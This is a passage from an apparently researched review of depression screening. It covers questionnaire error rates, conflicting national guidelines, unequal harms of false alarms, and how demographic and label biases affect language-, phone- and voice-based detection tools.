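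A false alarm does more harm when the follow-up is careless. If a doctor prescribes on the score alone, the patient can spend years on an unnecessary drug. Thombs and colleagues expect many patients to be in that position, because short visits leave little time for a proper assessment. The DISCOVER figures give this worry some support. About one in nine wrongly flagged people received a diagnosis within six months, and the share must be higher among those who saw a professional. But some of those diagnoses were of burnout, and others may have been correct.

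Dang and colleagues also consider one patient at a time, but correcting a false alarm takes clinical time that other patients need. Among 100 adults, the PHQ-9 produces 13 false alarms and 2 missed cases. How the two errors rank therefore depends on the clinic as well as on depression. A clinic with a long waiting list for therapy could reasonably accept fewer false alarms than a clinic with spare appointments, even if both care equally about missed cases.

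### The dispute over questionnaires

National bodies have reached opposite conclusions on whether screening does more good than harm. In 2023 the USPSTF recommended screening all adults, concluding with moderate certainty that the net benefit is moderate. In 2025 the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care strongly recommended against screening adults with a questionnaire and a cut-off score (Lang, Gray and colleagues, *Recommendation on screening adults for depression using a screening tool*, CMAJ). Both bodies accept that the PHQ-9 is about 85% sensitive and 85% specific, and they differ mainly over which trials to count as evidence.

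| | USPSTF, 2023 | Canadian task force, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 17, with 18,437 people | 3, with 3,804 people |
| Comparison | 4 trials had an unscreened control group; 13 screened everyone but gave results only to the intervention group's clinicians | Screening against usual care without it |
| Participants | General adults, older adults, and pregnant or postpartum women; 93% women overall | People with a recent acute heart problem, people with osteoarthritis, and mothers two months after birth |
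| Main results | Lower odds of depression at about six months (odds ratio 0.60, 95% interval 0.50 to 0.73) and higher odds of remission (1.58, 1.23 to 2.02) | Little or no effect on symptoms (−0.16 standard deviations, −0.35 to 0.02) or on quality of life |

The American result would be a substantial benefit. If 20% of patients would otherwise be depressed after six months, an odds ratio of 0.60 would lower that to about 13%. Each of the two odds ratios comes from eight pooled trials. But when the USPSTF pooled nine trials that reported average symptom scores, it found no clear improvement (a difference of −1.0 points, with an interval from −2.3 to 0.3).

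Most of the American trials tested more than screening. Thirteen of them compared clinicians who received the screening results with clinicians who did not, and most programmes added other support, such as care managers or staff training. Stevermer and Cronk call this a minor broadening of the question, from whether screening helps to whether sending the results to clinicians helps. Agarwal and Lang reply that nobody can then tell whether the screening or the extra care produced the benefit. Thombs and colleagues count only two of the 17 trials as direct tests of screening and describe both as small and methodologically weak. The USPSTF counts four trials with unscreened controls.

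They also object to what the USPSTF left out, naming three large randomized trials that found no improvement in mental health:

- In the UK, 44 general practices either screened patients with osteoarthritis for depression and anxiety or gave usual care (1,402 patients).
- In the US, researchers compared screening with usual care for 1,500 patients who had had acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or a closely related emergency, in the past 2 to 12 months.
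- In the UK armed forces, researchers compared screening after deployment with general mental health advice (10,190 personnel).

The Canadian task force used the osteoarthritis and heart trials. Stevermer and Cronk explain that the USPSTF excluded them because patients with a particular illness don't represent primary care in general. That is a fair objection to generalising from them, but it also applies to the third trial on the Canadian list, which enrolled new mothers in Hong Kong and is the only trial that both task forces used.

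The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care strongly recommends against screening for depression, even though it rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. Its *Depression in Adults (Update)* (2025) explains that the task force recommends against a service when it would certainly use substantial resources and nobody has demonstrated a benefit. The task force fears that following up false alarms would take care from people with known mental illness, who already struggle to get it in Canada. The USPSTF does not consider the cost of providing a service. The Canadians therefore count harms to other patients that the Americans largely leave out, so the two would still reach different positions even if they agreed on every trial.

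Several of the people in this dispute helped write the guidelines they defend. Stevermer was a member of the USPSTF when he wrote the editorial, Lang is first author of the Canadian guideline, and Thombs chaired the Canadian task force from 2017 to 2021, though he did not vote on its depression guidelines. The disagreement extends to pregnant and postpartum women, who were included in seven of the 17 American trials. The USPSTF recommends screening them, but Lang, Colquhoun and colleagues (2022) conditionally advise against it in *Recommendation on instrument-based screening for depression during pregnancy and the postpartum period*.

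Feedback trials test only whether telling patients their results helps them, so they are the closest match to an app that screens someone and displays a message. DISCOVER found no significant effect on depression, help-seeking or quality of life, and Sikorski and colleagues report that an earlier randomized trial of online feedback also found no benefit. How results are delivered may matter. In DEPSCREEN-INFO, a German trial in heart patients, both doctors and patients received the result, and depression had improved significantly six months later.

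A larger trial in German general practices, GET.FEEDBACK.GP, did not repeat that success. *Cost-effectiveness of targeted feedback interventions after depression screening in primary care* describes how staff handed out the results in closed envelopes just before the consultation. In one group only the doctor learned that the patient had screened positive, in another the patient also got written results, and in a third neither was told. Kreis and colleagues report that depression did not fall significantly more in the feedback groups, though some subgroups may have benefited. Roy-Byrne, a psychiatrist who commented on the trial, notes that screening only helps if patients then get effective treatment, which depends on primary care clinicians' skill and time and on access to specialists.

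Together, the trials give fairly good evidence that screening helps when a clinic also organises better care, but little evidence that screening alone helps. A clinic that buys an automated tool without adding staff to act on its flags is in the situation the Canadian task force considered. The UK tried something similar from 2006 to 2013, when it paid general practices to screen for depression. It stopped because, according to Thombs and colleagues, screening did not seem to improve access to mental health services much.

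### Why the same false alarm costs some people more

DISCOVER's reassuring results come from a favourable setting. Everyone in Kreis and colleagues' sample had health insurance, which in Germany covers psychotherapy, 97% were German citizens, and half had the highest school-leaving qualification. For these people, a false alarm led at most to an appointment covered by insurance, so the trial is weak evidence about anyone for whom seeing a doctor is expensive or risky.

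The best-documented difference between patients is financial. The USPSTF reports that treatment costs and lack of insurance tend to keep Black Americans and other racial and ethnic minorities from mental health services more often than they do White Americans. After a false alarm, an uninsured patient either pays the full cost of an assessment that finds nothing wrong or skips it and keeps worrying. The same barriers make missed cases more common. Clinicians are less likely to diagnose depression or anxiety in Black patients and Hispanic or Latino patients than in White patients, and these groups are less likely to receive mental health services than White or Asian American patients.

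Other differences are plausible but supported only by argument. A migrant may fear that a mental health record will count against a visa or residence application, or may not know who can see it. A parent may fear that an entry about depression will reach child-welfare services, since doctors in many places must report suspected neglect. None of the trials that either task force relied on appears to have measured such fears, though new mothers took part in many of them. Even if the authorities would not act on a screening result alone, the fear that they might can lead a parent to hide symptoms or avoid the clinic.

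False alarms can also cause problems for people whose jobs require health clearance. An American airline pilot must hold a medical certificate and report visits to health professionals, including a visit that rules out depression after a false alarm. The pilot could face questions, delays or time off work as a result. Soldiers and police officers may have similar worries.

If a false alarm does more harm to an uninsured patient than to an insured one, the threshold rule implies a higher threshold for the uninsured patient. But a higher threshold would miss more depressed people in a group in which doctors already tend to overlook depression. Free assessments and clear limits on who can see the result would reduce the harm of a false alarm without causing more missed cases.

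### Flags from schools, employers, platforms and the police

Schools and technology companies also scan people's words for signs of distress. Most of these systems look for self-harm or suicide risk, not depression, so their error rates are weak evidence about depression screening. But their flags may go to a parent, a school official or the police, and the person flagged may never meet the clinician whom Dang and colleagues rely on to correct mistakes.

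The best-documented cases in schools involve Gaggle, software that monitors students' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence and other problems. The Associated Press analysed its alerts in August 2025. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle raised about 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be no real issue, including more than 200 false alarms about homework. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalization under a state law. Some of those students may have been in real danger, but we can't tell from the total how many. Hospitalizing a student who was not in danger does far more harm than an unnecessary conversation with a doctor.

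Chatbot companies have begun to alert parents too. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that can notify a parent when its systems detect possible self-harm and trained reviewers see signs of acute distress. The company acknowledged that some alerts would be false but said it would rather send a false alarm than stay silent. This resembles Dang and colleagues' argument, with a parent in place of a clinician. The argument works if the parent responds well. A teenager whose distress has to do with home, or who has told a chatbot something a parent would punish, could be worse off after an alert, whether or not it was correct.

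The rarer a condition is, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a detector caught 99% of these users and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, about 87% of the people it flagged would still be false alarms, which is why human review matters.

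A detected case can also end the same way as a missed one if nobody acts on the flag. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that the company did not intervene. OpenAI denies responsibility.

Unlike a parent or a doctor, an employer can save money by avoiding a worker who might fall ill. A wrongly flagged employee could lose a promotion without ever learning why. This concern rests more on incentives than on documented cases, but regulators have taken it seriously. The EU's AI Act has banned most AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools since February 2025. It exempts medical and safety uses, but the European Commission's guidelines say this exemption does not cover detecting burnout or depression at work.

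The police may get involved when someone appears to be in immediate danger. Software could then influence the outcome a second time, because some emergency call centres are starting to use AI to sort calls. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how 11 language models rated the urgency of 15 invented emergency calls. Each call had two versions that differed only in one detail about a person involved, such as Islamic dress, sex, or a description of the suspect as a Black man. Ratings ran from 1 (no police response) to 5 (immediate specialised response), and the researchers ran every version 30 times in English and in Mandarin.

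The detail mattered mainly when the call's urgency was unclear. In six calls about violence in progress, such as a stabbing, changing it moved the average rating by 0.015 points. In nine ambiguous calls, such as one about a man loitering near a monument, the average shift was 0.207 points, and all 34 shifts of half a point or more came from this group. Guey and colleagues appear to have grouped the calls after seeing which produced bias, which may exaggerate the contrast.

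The bias sometimes ran in an unexpected direction. Islamic dress or a Muslim name led most models to rate an abandoned bag at a subway station as more urgent, but led some to rate the man at the monument as much less urgent. When a caller said that a Black man had followed them home, the models on average gave the call a lower priority than when the caller did not mention race. Average shifts by sex were about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, and average shifts by race were about half as large.

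None of the 15 calls was about someone's mental health, so the test is only indirect evidence about police visits that follow a self-harm flag. A call reporting such a flag would probably resemble those in the ambiguous group, though. The caller might be a company or school official with a few lines of text and no witness, and no crime would be in progress. Underrating the call could leave a suicidal person without help, and overrating it could send armed officers to the home of someone who is well.

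## Why the same signal means different things in different groups

A screening tool learns which cues go with depression on average across the people in its training data. That average can be wrong for a particular group in two ways. The group's usual level of a cue may differ. For example, older people may use their phones less than younger people whether or not they are depressed. The cue's link to depression may also differ, so that a warning sign in one group is unrelated to depression in another, or even goes with better health.

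### What one cut-off does to different groups

An invented example shows how each difference changes the errors. Suppose a tool scores people on a single cue, and the scores follow a bell curve. In the training data, depressed people score one standard deviation higher than well people on average, and the developers set the cut-off at the depressed average. The table applies that cut-off to groups in which the cue behaves differently. A "higher" or "lower" level differs by half a standard deviation.

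| How the cue behaves in the group | Well people flagged | Depressed people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| As in the training data | 16% | 50% |
| Same link, higher usual level | 31% | 69% |
| Same link, lower usual level | 7% | 31% |
| No link, higher usual level | 31% | 31% |
| Reversed link | 50% | 16% |

If a group usually shows more of the signal, its members score higher, so the tool catches more of its depressed members and wrongly flags more of its well ones. A lower usual level does the opposite. In both cases the score still separates depressed people from well ones, and a separate cut-off for the group would restore the original error rates. If the signal has no link to depression in a group, no cut-off can help, because any cut-off flags the same share of depressed and well people.

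Kintsugi Voice flagged women more often than men whether or not they were depressed, so its errors seem to come from women scoring higher overall.

### The word "I"

Depressed people tend to say "I", "me" and "my" more often, which psychologists usually interpret as self-focus. *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, lists this among the most recognised verbal markers of depression. The difference is small, though. In the primary care conversations analysed in *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026), such words made up about 6.9% of what depressed patients said and 6.5% of what other patients said. If a group's ordinary rate were half a percentage point higher, its well members would look like typical depressed patients on this measure.

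Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, tested whether the link between language and depression holds for both Black and White Americans. They recruited 868 English-speaking Facebook users, half Black and half White, with similar ages and gender balance in the two groups. Participants completed the PHQ-9 and shared their status updates.

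In the sample as a whole, people with more severe depression used more "I" words, but when the data were split by race, the link held only for White users. Black users said "I" more than White users overall, and about equally often whether or not they were depressed. The researchers checked whether "I" use varied too little among Black users for a link to appear, and found a similar spread in both groups.

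Rai and colleagues used software to group the words in the posts into topics. In the full sample, 23 topics about negative emotion were associated with depression. Five of them, including worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging, were associated with depression severity only in White users. The other 18 showed no significant difference by race.

The team then trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores from the posts, using a similar amount of text from each group. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one:

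| | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Trained on Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |

The model trained on White users accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores among White users and under 2% among Black users, as measured by the squared correlation between its predictions and the scores.

Training on Black users' posts didn't solve the problem, since the resulting model did no better on Black users than the model trained on White users' posts. Replacing the word counts with BERT, a language model that represents words in context, didn't help either. With BERT, the correlation for Black users was 0.104 after training on White users and 0.058 after training on Black users, and the second was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Still, about 430 people per group is a small training set, and newer language models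 might find markers that BERT missed.

Rai and colleagues did not count false alarms, so the effect on Black users who are not depressed is inferred. If a tool flagged people for saying "I" often, Black users would resemble the group in the first table whose signal is usually higher and is not linked to depression. With that table's invented figures, the tool would wrongly flag 31% of Black users and 16% of White users who are not depressed. If 11% of each group were depressed, 28% of the flagged White users would be depressed, but only 11% of the flagged Black users, which is no better than picking people at random. Real tools combine many cues, so the gap could be much smaller.

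The researchers suggest that depression may not show in Black users' written language, or that it may show in words the study didn't examine or in tone and speech rate. They also mention research suggesting that Black and European Americans think of the self differently. The groups were matched on age and gender, but differences in income or in what they use Facebook for could also explain the result. The PHQ-9 may also measure depression less well in one of the groups, which the next section discusses.

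People in different groups may also write about different troubles. In *Using Open-Ended Stressor Responses to Predict Depressive Symptoms across Demographics*, Aguirre, Dredze and Resnik (2022) analysed 2,607 survey answers about people's biggest source of stress. Hispanic and Latino respondents wrote more than others about government, bereavement and basic needs, and White respondents wrote more about family and ways of coping. Women used more first-person words than men. Models trained on the answers predicted depressive symptoms best for Hispanic and Latino respondents and worst for Asian Americans, so the gap was not simply between the White majority and everyone else.

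No later study appears to have repeated Rai and colleagues' comparison for depression. The nearest parallel is *Predictors of Loneliness in Older Adults Using Multimodal Analysis of Speech* (2026). Less lonely White participants talked more about other people in general, while less lonely Black participants talked more about the past and used more words like "she" and "they". No standard word category was associated with high loneliness in Black participants. These correlations were all weak (under 0.2), and loneliness is not depression, but the differences between groups fit Rai and colleagues' results.

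Apart from any effect of race, the link between "I" use and depression can depend on the topic. Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026), in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, asked 457 American students to write about either the saddest or the happiest experience they could think of. "I" use rose with depressive symptoms in the sad stories (a correlation of 0.15) but not in the happy ones. A tool that reads ordinary posts can't control the topic, so it may find little sign of depression in someone who mostly shares good news.

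### Languages that leave "I" out

In many languages, speakers routinely drop the subject of a sentence. A Turkish verb ending already shows who is acting, so speakers often add the separate word for "I" only for emphasis or contrast. *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents*, a study of Turkish teenagers, found no relation between use of this word and depressive scores. If developers applied an English cut-off for the use of "I" to such a language, they would probably miss many depressed people, because everyone would use the word less often.

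Studies in Korean and Chinese mostly agree, but each has a complication. Min, Yeum and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*, analysed 304 interviews with 92 patients in Seoul and found no link between "I" words and severity of depression. They suggest one reason is that Korean speakers often drop pronouns. Another is that all the patients had bipolar disorder, which may have blurred the contrast between more and less depressed people. The team also machine-translated the interviews into English before counting words. English usually requires a subject, so the software had to supply many of the pronouns, and the counts may partly reflect the translation rather than the patients' own words.

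*Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) predicted the depression scores of 789 users of Weibo, a Chinese social network. The best model did not include the word "I". Lyu and colleagues suggest this is because Chinese writers can leave out the subject of a sentence, and because they also use "I" to create closeness with the reader, which has little to do with self-focus. Depressed users also used the plural "you" more often, the reverse of the English pattern.

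Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Expressions of Depression and Anxiety in Chinese Psycho-counseling*, found the same in 735 text-based counselling sessions with 82 clients. Clients used "I" about equally often regardless of how depressed they were, but more depressed clients used more negative words. Ma and colleagues note that counselling already centres on the client, so the setting, like the language, could explain the result.

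However, *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that students with depressive symptoms used more "I" words when asked to recall negative memories. That matches what Tuck and colleagues found in English, so the topic probably matters in both languages. Chinese grammar makes "I" a weaker cue but doesn't remove it.

Negative words seem to carry over better between groups. Wang and colleagues found that students with depressive symptoms used more of them when recalling both good and bad memories. *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis*, which compared speakers from Northern Ireland, Italy and Russia, found that depressed people spoke less than healthy people, and more negatively. Even these cues need to be checked in each group, since five topics tracked depression only in White Facebook users.

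### When patients use their own words

A language model that reads a patient's account doesn't rely on counting particular words, but its answer can still depend on how the patient tells the story. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell each of 1,000 cases from a medical exam dataset in the voices of a clinician, a patient under financial and work strain, and a patient who talks about family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors. A separate check confirmed that each retelling kept the original facts.

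All 12 open models tested were less accurate on the patients' accounts than on the clinician's. Average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinician's version, 54.6% for the patient under strain and 53.1% for the patient who used metaphors, so the models made about 26% more errors on the patients' accounts. One patient denied having hallucinations by saying, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Most of the models chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. When the denial was worded as "no hallucinations", most of them chose the right diagnosis.

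Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke barely helped. The gap roughly halved when each model first rewrote the account as a clinical note and then answered from the note. But the rewriting introduced false details. About a third of the rewritten patient accounts gave an age in years that the patient had not stated.

The study covers general medicine, so it is only indirect evidence about depression. The patients' versions were synthetic, more than twice as long as the clinician's version, and generated with a setting that makes output more random, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. The models were also fairly small, and Singh and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial ones. Still, the problem could easily arise in depression screening, because many people describe depression as tiredness, pain or family trouble, and a model that relies on textbook symptoms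 may not detect it.

### Phones and movement

The clearest evidence that a cue's link to depression can reverse comes from phone data. In *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools* (2024), Adler, Stamatis and colleagues studied 650 American adults who let an Android app record their location and screen unlocks for 16 weeks between 2019 and 2021 and filled in the PHQ-8 every three weeks. The team trained a model to predict from two weeks of phone data whether a person would score 10 or more. In 46% of cases the person did, because the study deliberately recruited many people with symptoms.

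The best model reached an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.55. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen depressed person a higher risk score than a randomly chosen well person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Part of the problem is that the model ranked some groups too high or too low as a whole. Adler and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated tool that perfectly separates depressed from well people within a younger and an older group, but gives every younger person a higher score than any older person. Its AUC is 1 in each group but only 0.75 for everyone together, because well younger people score higher than depressed older people.

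To measure this in the real model, they compared well people in each group with depressed people from all the other groups, and then did the reverse. A figure below 50% means that the model got the order wrong more often than right:

| Comparison | Group | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Well people in the group against depressed people outside it | Unemployed | 38% |
| | Family income under $20,000 | 42% |
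| | Aged 65 to 74 | 46% |
| | Uninsured | 47% |
| Depressed people in the group against well people outside it | Employed | 43% |
| | Family income of $100,000 or more | 45% |
| | Insured | 47% |

An unemployed person without depression got a higher risk score than a depressed person from another group 62% of the time. If a clinic used this model to offer assessments to the highest scorers, people without depression who were poor or out of work would take places that depressed people with jobs needed.

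Adler and colleagues traced some of these errors to particular cues. The model predicted lower risk for people who used their phones often in the morning. Frequent morning use was associated with less depression among people aged 18 to 25, but with more among those aged 65 to 74. Older people also used their phones less in the morning, which probably helped raise their risk scores whether or not they were depressed.

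The links between movement and depression reversed depending on people's circumstances. The model associated more regular daily movement with a lower risk of depression, as earlier research had suggested. Each standard deviation increase in regularity was associated with roughly 15% lower odds of depression among employed people, but roughly 55% higher odds among people on disability. More time spent travelling was associated with less depression in insured people and more in uninsured people. Visiting a wider mix of places was associated with less depression in middle-income families and more in the poorest.

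The researchers suggest that movement may reflect work, friends and errands for someone with a steady income, but stressful trips to sort out benefit payments for someone on disability or a low income. The data also come from the COVID-19 pandemic, when travelling often meant that a low-paid worker could not stay at home, so it is uncertain whether the reversals would appear in 2026.

Some of the groups were also small, with 72 people on disability, 43 uninsured and only 22 aged 65 to 74. The shifts in score were small too. After accounting for other characteristics, being unemployed added about 0.03 to the predicted risk of someone without depression, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a small shift can change how many people rank by risk only because the model barely separated people with depression from those without it.

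If a cue means different things for different people, one answer is to compare each person with their own past. Adler and colleagues tried this with phone data, and the AUC rose to 0.68. But repeating each person's first PHQ-8 result as the prediction for every later one gave an AUC above 0.80, so a single questionnaire predicted better than the phone data.

Newer papers support the general finding that phone-based models transfer badly, though they mostly cite earlier experiments. *PULSE* (2026) describes a comparison of 18 algorithms on four datasets, in which many models performed near chance on datasets they weren't trained on. It also cites work in which models predicted mood poorly across countries but much better when tailored to each country. *OAK-Mind* (2026) cites a study in which location data predicted depression much worse in a large, mixed sample than in a smaller group of students.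 These results fit Adler and colleagues' explanation but don't test it, because none shows which cues changed meaning.

### Pitch and voice quality

Voices differ between groups for reasons that have nothing to do with mood. Men's vocal folds are usually larger than women's, so their voices are deeper. Depression also affects pitch, making speech more monotonous, so a tool that detects depression from speech relies partly on the same features that distinguish men from women.

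Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024), in *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, measured this overlap in 107 recorded interviews, 31 of them with people who scored as depressed on the PHQ-8. Of the 20 voice features that best distinguished depressed speakers, 11 also differed between men and women. The top five, four of them measures of pitch, were all among the 20 that best distinguished men from women.

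A model using all 88 features did no better than chance. Transforming the features to hide the speaker's gender while preserving signs of depression improved performance. But most versions of the adjusted model flagged far more men than were depressed, so hiding gender did not equalise the errors.

Their evidence on race is much more limited and comes from a separate study of anxiety, in which 30 native English speakers gave speeches. White women spoke about 1.6 semitones higher than Black women, and White men about 2.4 semitones higher than Black men. Black and Hispanic men had more jitter and shimmer (small irregularities in the pitch and loudness of the voice) than White men. Jitter can also rise with anxiety, so a tool could misclassify one group's ordinary voice as distressed.

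The study included only three Black women and two Hispanic women, and its statistical tests appear to have treated several speeches by the same person as if they came from different people. The differences between groups are therefore less certain than they look. The study also did not test whether these differences change depression scores.

The anxiety model made different errors by race. It predicted average anxiety of 50 to 52 points for every group, although Black women reported about 42 and Hispanic men about 57. It therefore overestimated anxiety in Black speakers and underestimated it in Hispanic men. Voice differences may not be the cause, because a model that has learned very little will predict close to the average for everyone, so it will be wrong for any group far from the average.

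Recent studies agree more about gender. *Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection* (2025) reports that three speech models all detected depression better in women than in men before any correction. By contrast, *Predicting PANSS symptoms in schizophrenia spectrum disorders using speech only*, which used recordings in several languages, found no large overall bias by age, sex or education, though predictions for one symptom were worse for men. Its model used general speech representations learned from audio, which may depend less on pitch than hand-picked features do. It is unknown whether this result would hold for depression.

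### When group membership itself raises the score

A tool can also treat two groups differently when a cue has the same level and the same link to depression in both, if one group is depressed more often in the training set. Yang and colleagues used interviews from DAIC-WOZ, a collection that many voice researchers rely on. In the portion used for training in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 24 of the 63 women (38%) scored as depressed, against 19 of the 79 men (24%).

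If a tool could detect only a speaker's sex, its best estimate of the chance of depression would be 38% for every woman and 24% for every man. Other evidence then raises or lowers that estimate. Suppose a recording contains signs that are twice as common in depressed speakers as in well ones. These signs raise the estimate to 55% for a woman and 39% for a man. At a cut-off of 50%, the tool flags the woman and not the man, even though it found the same signs in both recordings. The tool can usually infer a speaker's sex from pitch, so nobody has to supply it.

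Whether it is a mistake for a tool to score women higher than men with the same signs depends on the people screened. Yang and colleagues cite a review that estimated that 5.8% of women and 3.5% of men worldwide have major depression in a given year. If a clinic's patients have the same gap, a calibrated score should be somewhat higher for a woman than for a man with the same signs, though it may or may not be fair to use that information. If the gap is larger in the training data than among the patients, the tool will wrongly flag more well women and miss more depressed men. Hu and colleagues' test recordings had almost no gap (7 of 24 women and 7 of 23 men were depressed), so a model that scored women higher for the same signs would probably be less accurate on them.

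Bailey and Plumbley (2020), in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, were the first to point out the gender imbalance in DAIC-WOZ. They rebuilt an established voice model and retrained it on a balanced set, with 14 depressed and 14 well speakers of each sex. Its average F1 score fell from 0.63 to 0.54, and its score for detecting depressed women fell most, from 0.62 to 0.40. The original model had apparently gained some of its performance by recognising that a speaker was a woman. Lost training data probably explains little of the drop, because the original method also discarded many recordings to balance depressed and well speakers.

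Versions of the model that worked from raw audio changed much less after balancing, and some improved slightly. The evaluation covered only 35 people, so a few individuals could have moved the scores a lot. Hu and colleagues now treat the problem as established, and try to fix it by estimating how much the speaker's gender alone adds to the score and subtracting that amount.

The same mechanism could explain why Kintsugi Voice flagged more women. Its training weighted depressed and well speakers equally, but this does not remove a difference in prevalence between the sexes. Women's higher pitch could also have raised their scores directly, and published error rates alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. The developers could test them by retraining the tool with the same share of depressed people among men and women and checking how much of the gap remained.

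## When the reference diagnosis is itself biased

A false alarm occurs when the tool flags someone whom the reference label classifies as not depressed. If the label is wrong, a correct flag is counted as an error, and a missed case can be counted as a correct result. Developers mostly use a questionnaire score, a diagnosis in medical records or a structured clinical interview as the label.

Dang and colleagues tested risk models on four datasets, each with its own label for depression. An American survey used a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, while UK Biobank, a large British health study, used hospital or self-reported diagnoses. French students had a medical assessment if they screened positive, and American children at risk of maltreatment answered a question about depression at 18. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may be noisy, but leave biased labels outside the study's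 scope. Their comparisons between groups therefore hold only if each label is about equally accurate in every group.

### Questionnaire scores

A tool that predicted PHQ-9 results perfectly would repeat all of the questionnaire's false alarms and missed cases, and testing it against the PHQ-9 would reveal none of these errors. *Is there a mental health diagnostic crisis in primary care?* lists conditions that can raise PHQ-9 scores without depression, including generalised anxiety, post-traumatic stress, substance use, anaemia and an underactive thyroid. Adler and colleagues averaged several PHQ-8 results to get a steadier label for their phone data. Averaging reduces random variation, but it can't remove a bias that pushes every answer in the same direction.

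Comparing groups by questionnaire score requires measurement invariance, which means that the same score reflects the same severity in every group. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* (Galenkamp, Stronks and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a Turkish and a Dutch person who are equally depressed, and so should be equally likely to report tiredness on more than half of the days. If Turkish people more commonly express depression as tiredness, the Turkish person will score higher despite being no more depressed.

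To test for this, researchers fit a model in which an unobserved severity drives the answers to all the items. They then force more and more of the model to be the same in every group, and check whether it still fits the answers:

- Configural invariance means that the items cluster in the same way in every group.
- Metric invariance means that each item is also equally strongly tied to severity.
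- Strong, or scalar, invariance means that people with the same severity also tend to give the same answers, so no group answers systematically higher or lower.
- Strict invariance means that the unexplained variation in each item is also equal.

The PHQ-9 does well on these tests. Galenkamp and colleagues studied 23,182 Amsterdam residents of Dutch, South-Asian Surinamese, African Surinamese, Ghanaian, Turkish and Moroccan origin, and the PHQ-9 passed at all four levels in both men and women. *Factorial invariance of the Spanish version of the PHQ-9* reports that the items kept a single structure across 15 Latin American and Caribbean countries. *Adaptation to San Martín Quechua and psychometric analysis* found invariance by age, sex and education in Peru, and cites a similar result for age and sex among 90,846 people in Brazil.

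One exception is an earlier Dutch study of patients at high risk of depression, cited by Galenkamp and colleagues, in which the PHQ-9 was only partly invariant between men of Surinamese and Dutch origin. Shaff, Kahn and Wilcox (2024), in *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, found no difference between subgroups of multiracial Americans, but the question about death and self-harm worked differently across generations, with younger people more likely to say yes. An older questionnaire, the CES-D, fails more clearly. According to *The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale*, even the most depressed men tend to report crying only some or a little of the time, while women report more crying as depression deepens. A tool trained on that item would underestimate depression in men.

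Passing these tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they detect bias in an item only by comparing it with the other items. If stigma led a group to understate all nine symptoms by a similar amount, the tests would miss it and the group would look less depressed. The tests also can't detect symptoms that the questionnaire leaves out. Who took part matters too, since only 28% of the people invited to the Amsterdam study did.

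Checking scores against interviews gives a more direct answer, and it shows some differences between groups. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (2021) pooled many studies and found that specificity was typically about 3 percentage points higher in men than in women, and 5 points higher in people aged 60 or over than in younger people. The questionnaire would therefore wrongly flag about 30 more people among 1,000 women without major depression than among 1,000 men without it. *New cut-off points of PHQ-9 and its variants, in Costa Rica* argues for lower PHQ-8 cut-offs in men and higher ones in women, because the usual cut-offs would under-diagnose men and over-diagnose women.

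The best cut-off also varies between languages, and between studies in the same language. *Validity of the Spanish-Language Patient Health Questionnaires 2 and 9* found that it ranged from 5 to 12, and *Validity of the Chinese Language Patient Health Questionnaire 2 and 9* found a range of 6 to 11, with 10 the best in 6 of 15 studies. *Factors Associated with Depressive Symptoms Among Korean Young Adults by Sex* used 6, citing evidence that the best cut-offs tend to be lower in East Asian populations. Some of this spread is probably chance, since the best cut-off in a small study depends partly on which patients happened to be in it. But if 6 is right for Korean speakers, a label based on 10 classifies depressed people who score 6 to 9 as not depressed, and when a tool correctly flags them, those flags are counted as false alarms.

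### Questionnaires and chronic pain

Pain can cause poor sleep and tiredness, which the PHQ counts as signs of depression. Two recent studies appear to disagree about whether this inflates the scores of people in pain.

*Reliability and equivalence of the 8-item version of the Patient Health Questionnaire* used a representative survey of 30,983 American adults. Clinically significant depressive symptoms were present in 3.5% of people without chronic pain, 20.1% of those with it and 34.8% of those with severely limiting pain. The PHQ-8 passed tests of configural, metric and scalar equivalence, so the researchers concluded that the higher rates were real. Pigott's 2026 university press release, *Study validates accuracy of depression screening for people with chronic pain*, quotes lead author Jennifer De La Rosa as saying that a positive screen is "just as reliable" in patients with chronic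 pain.

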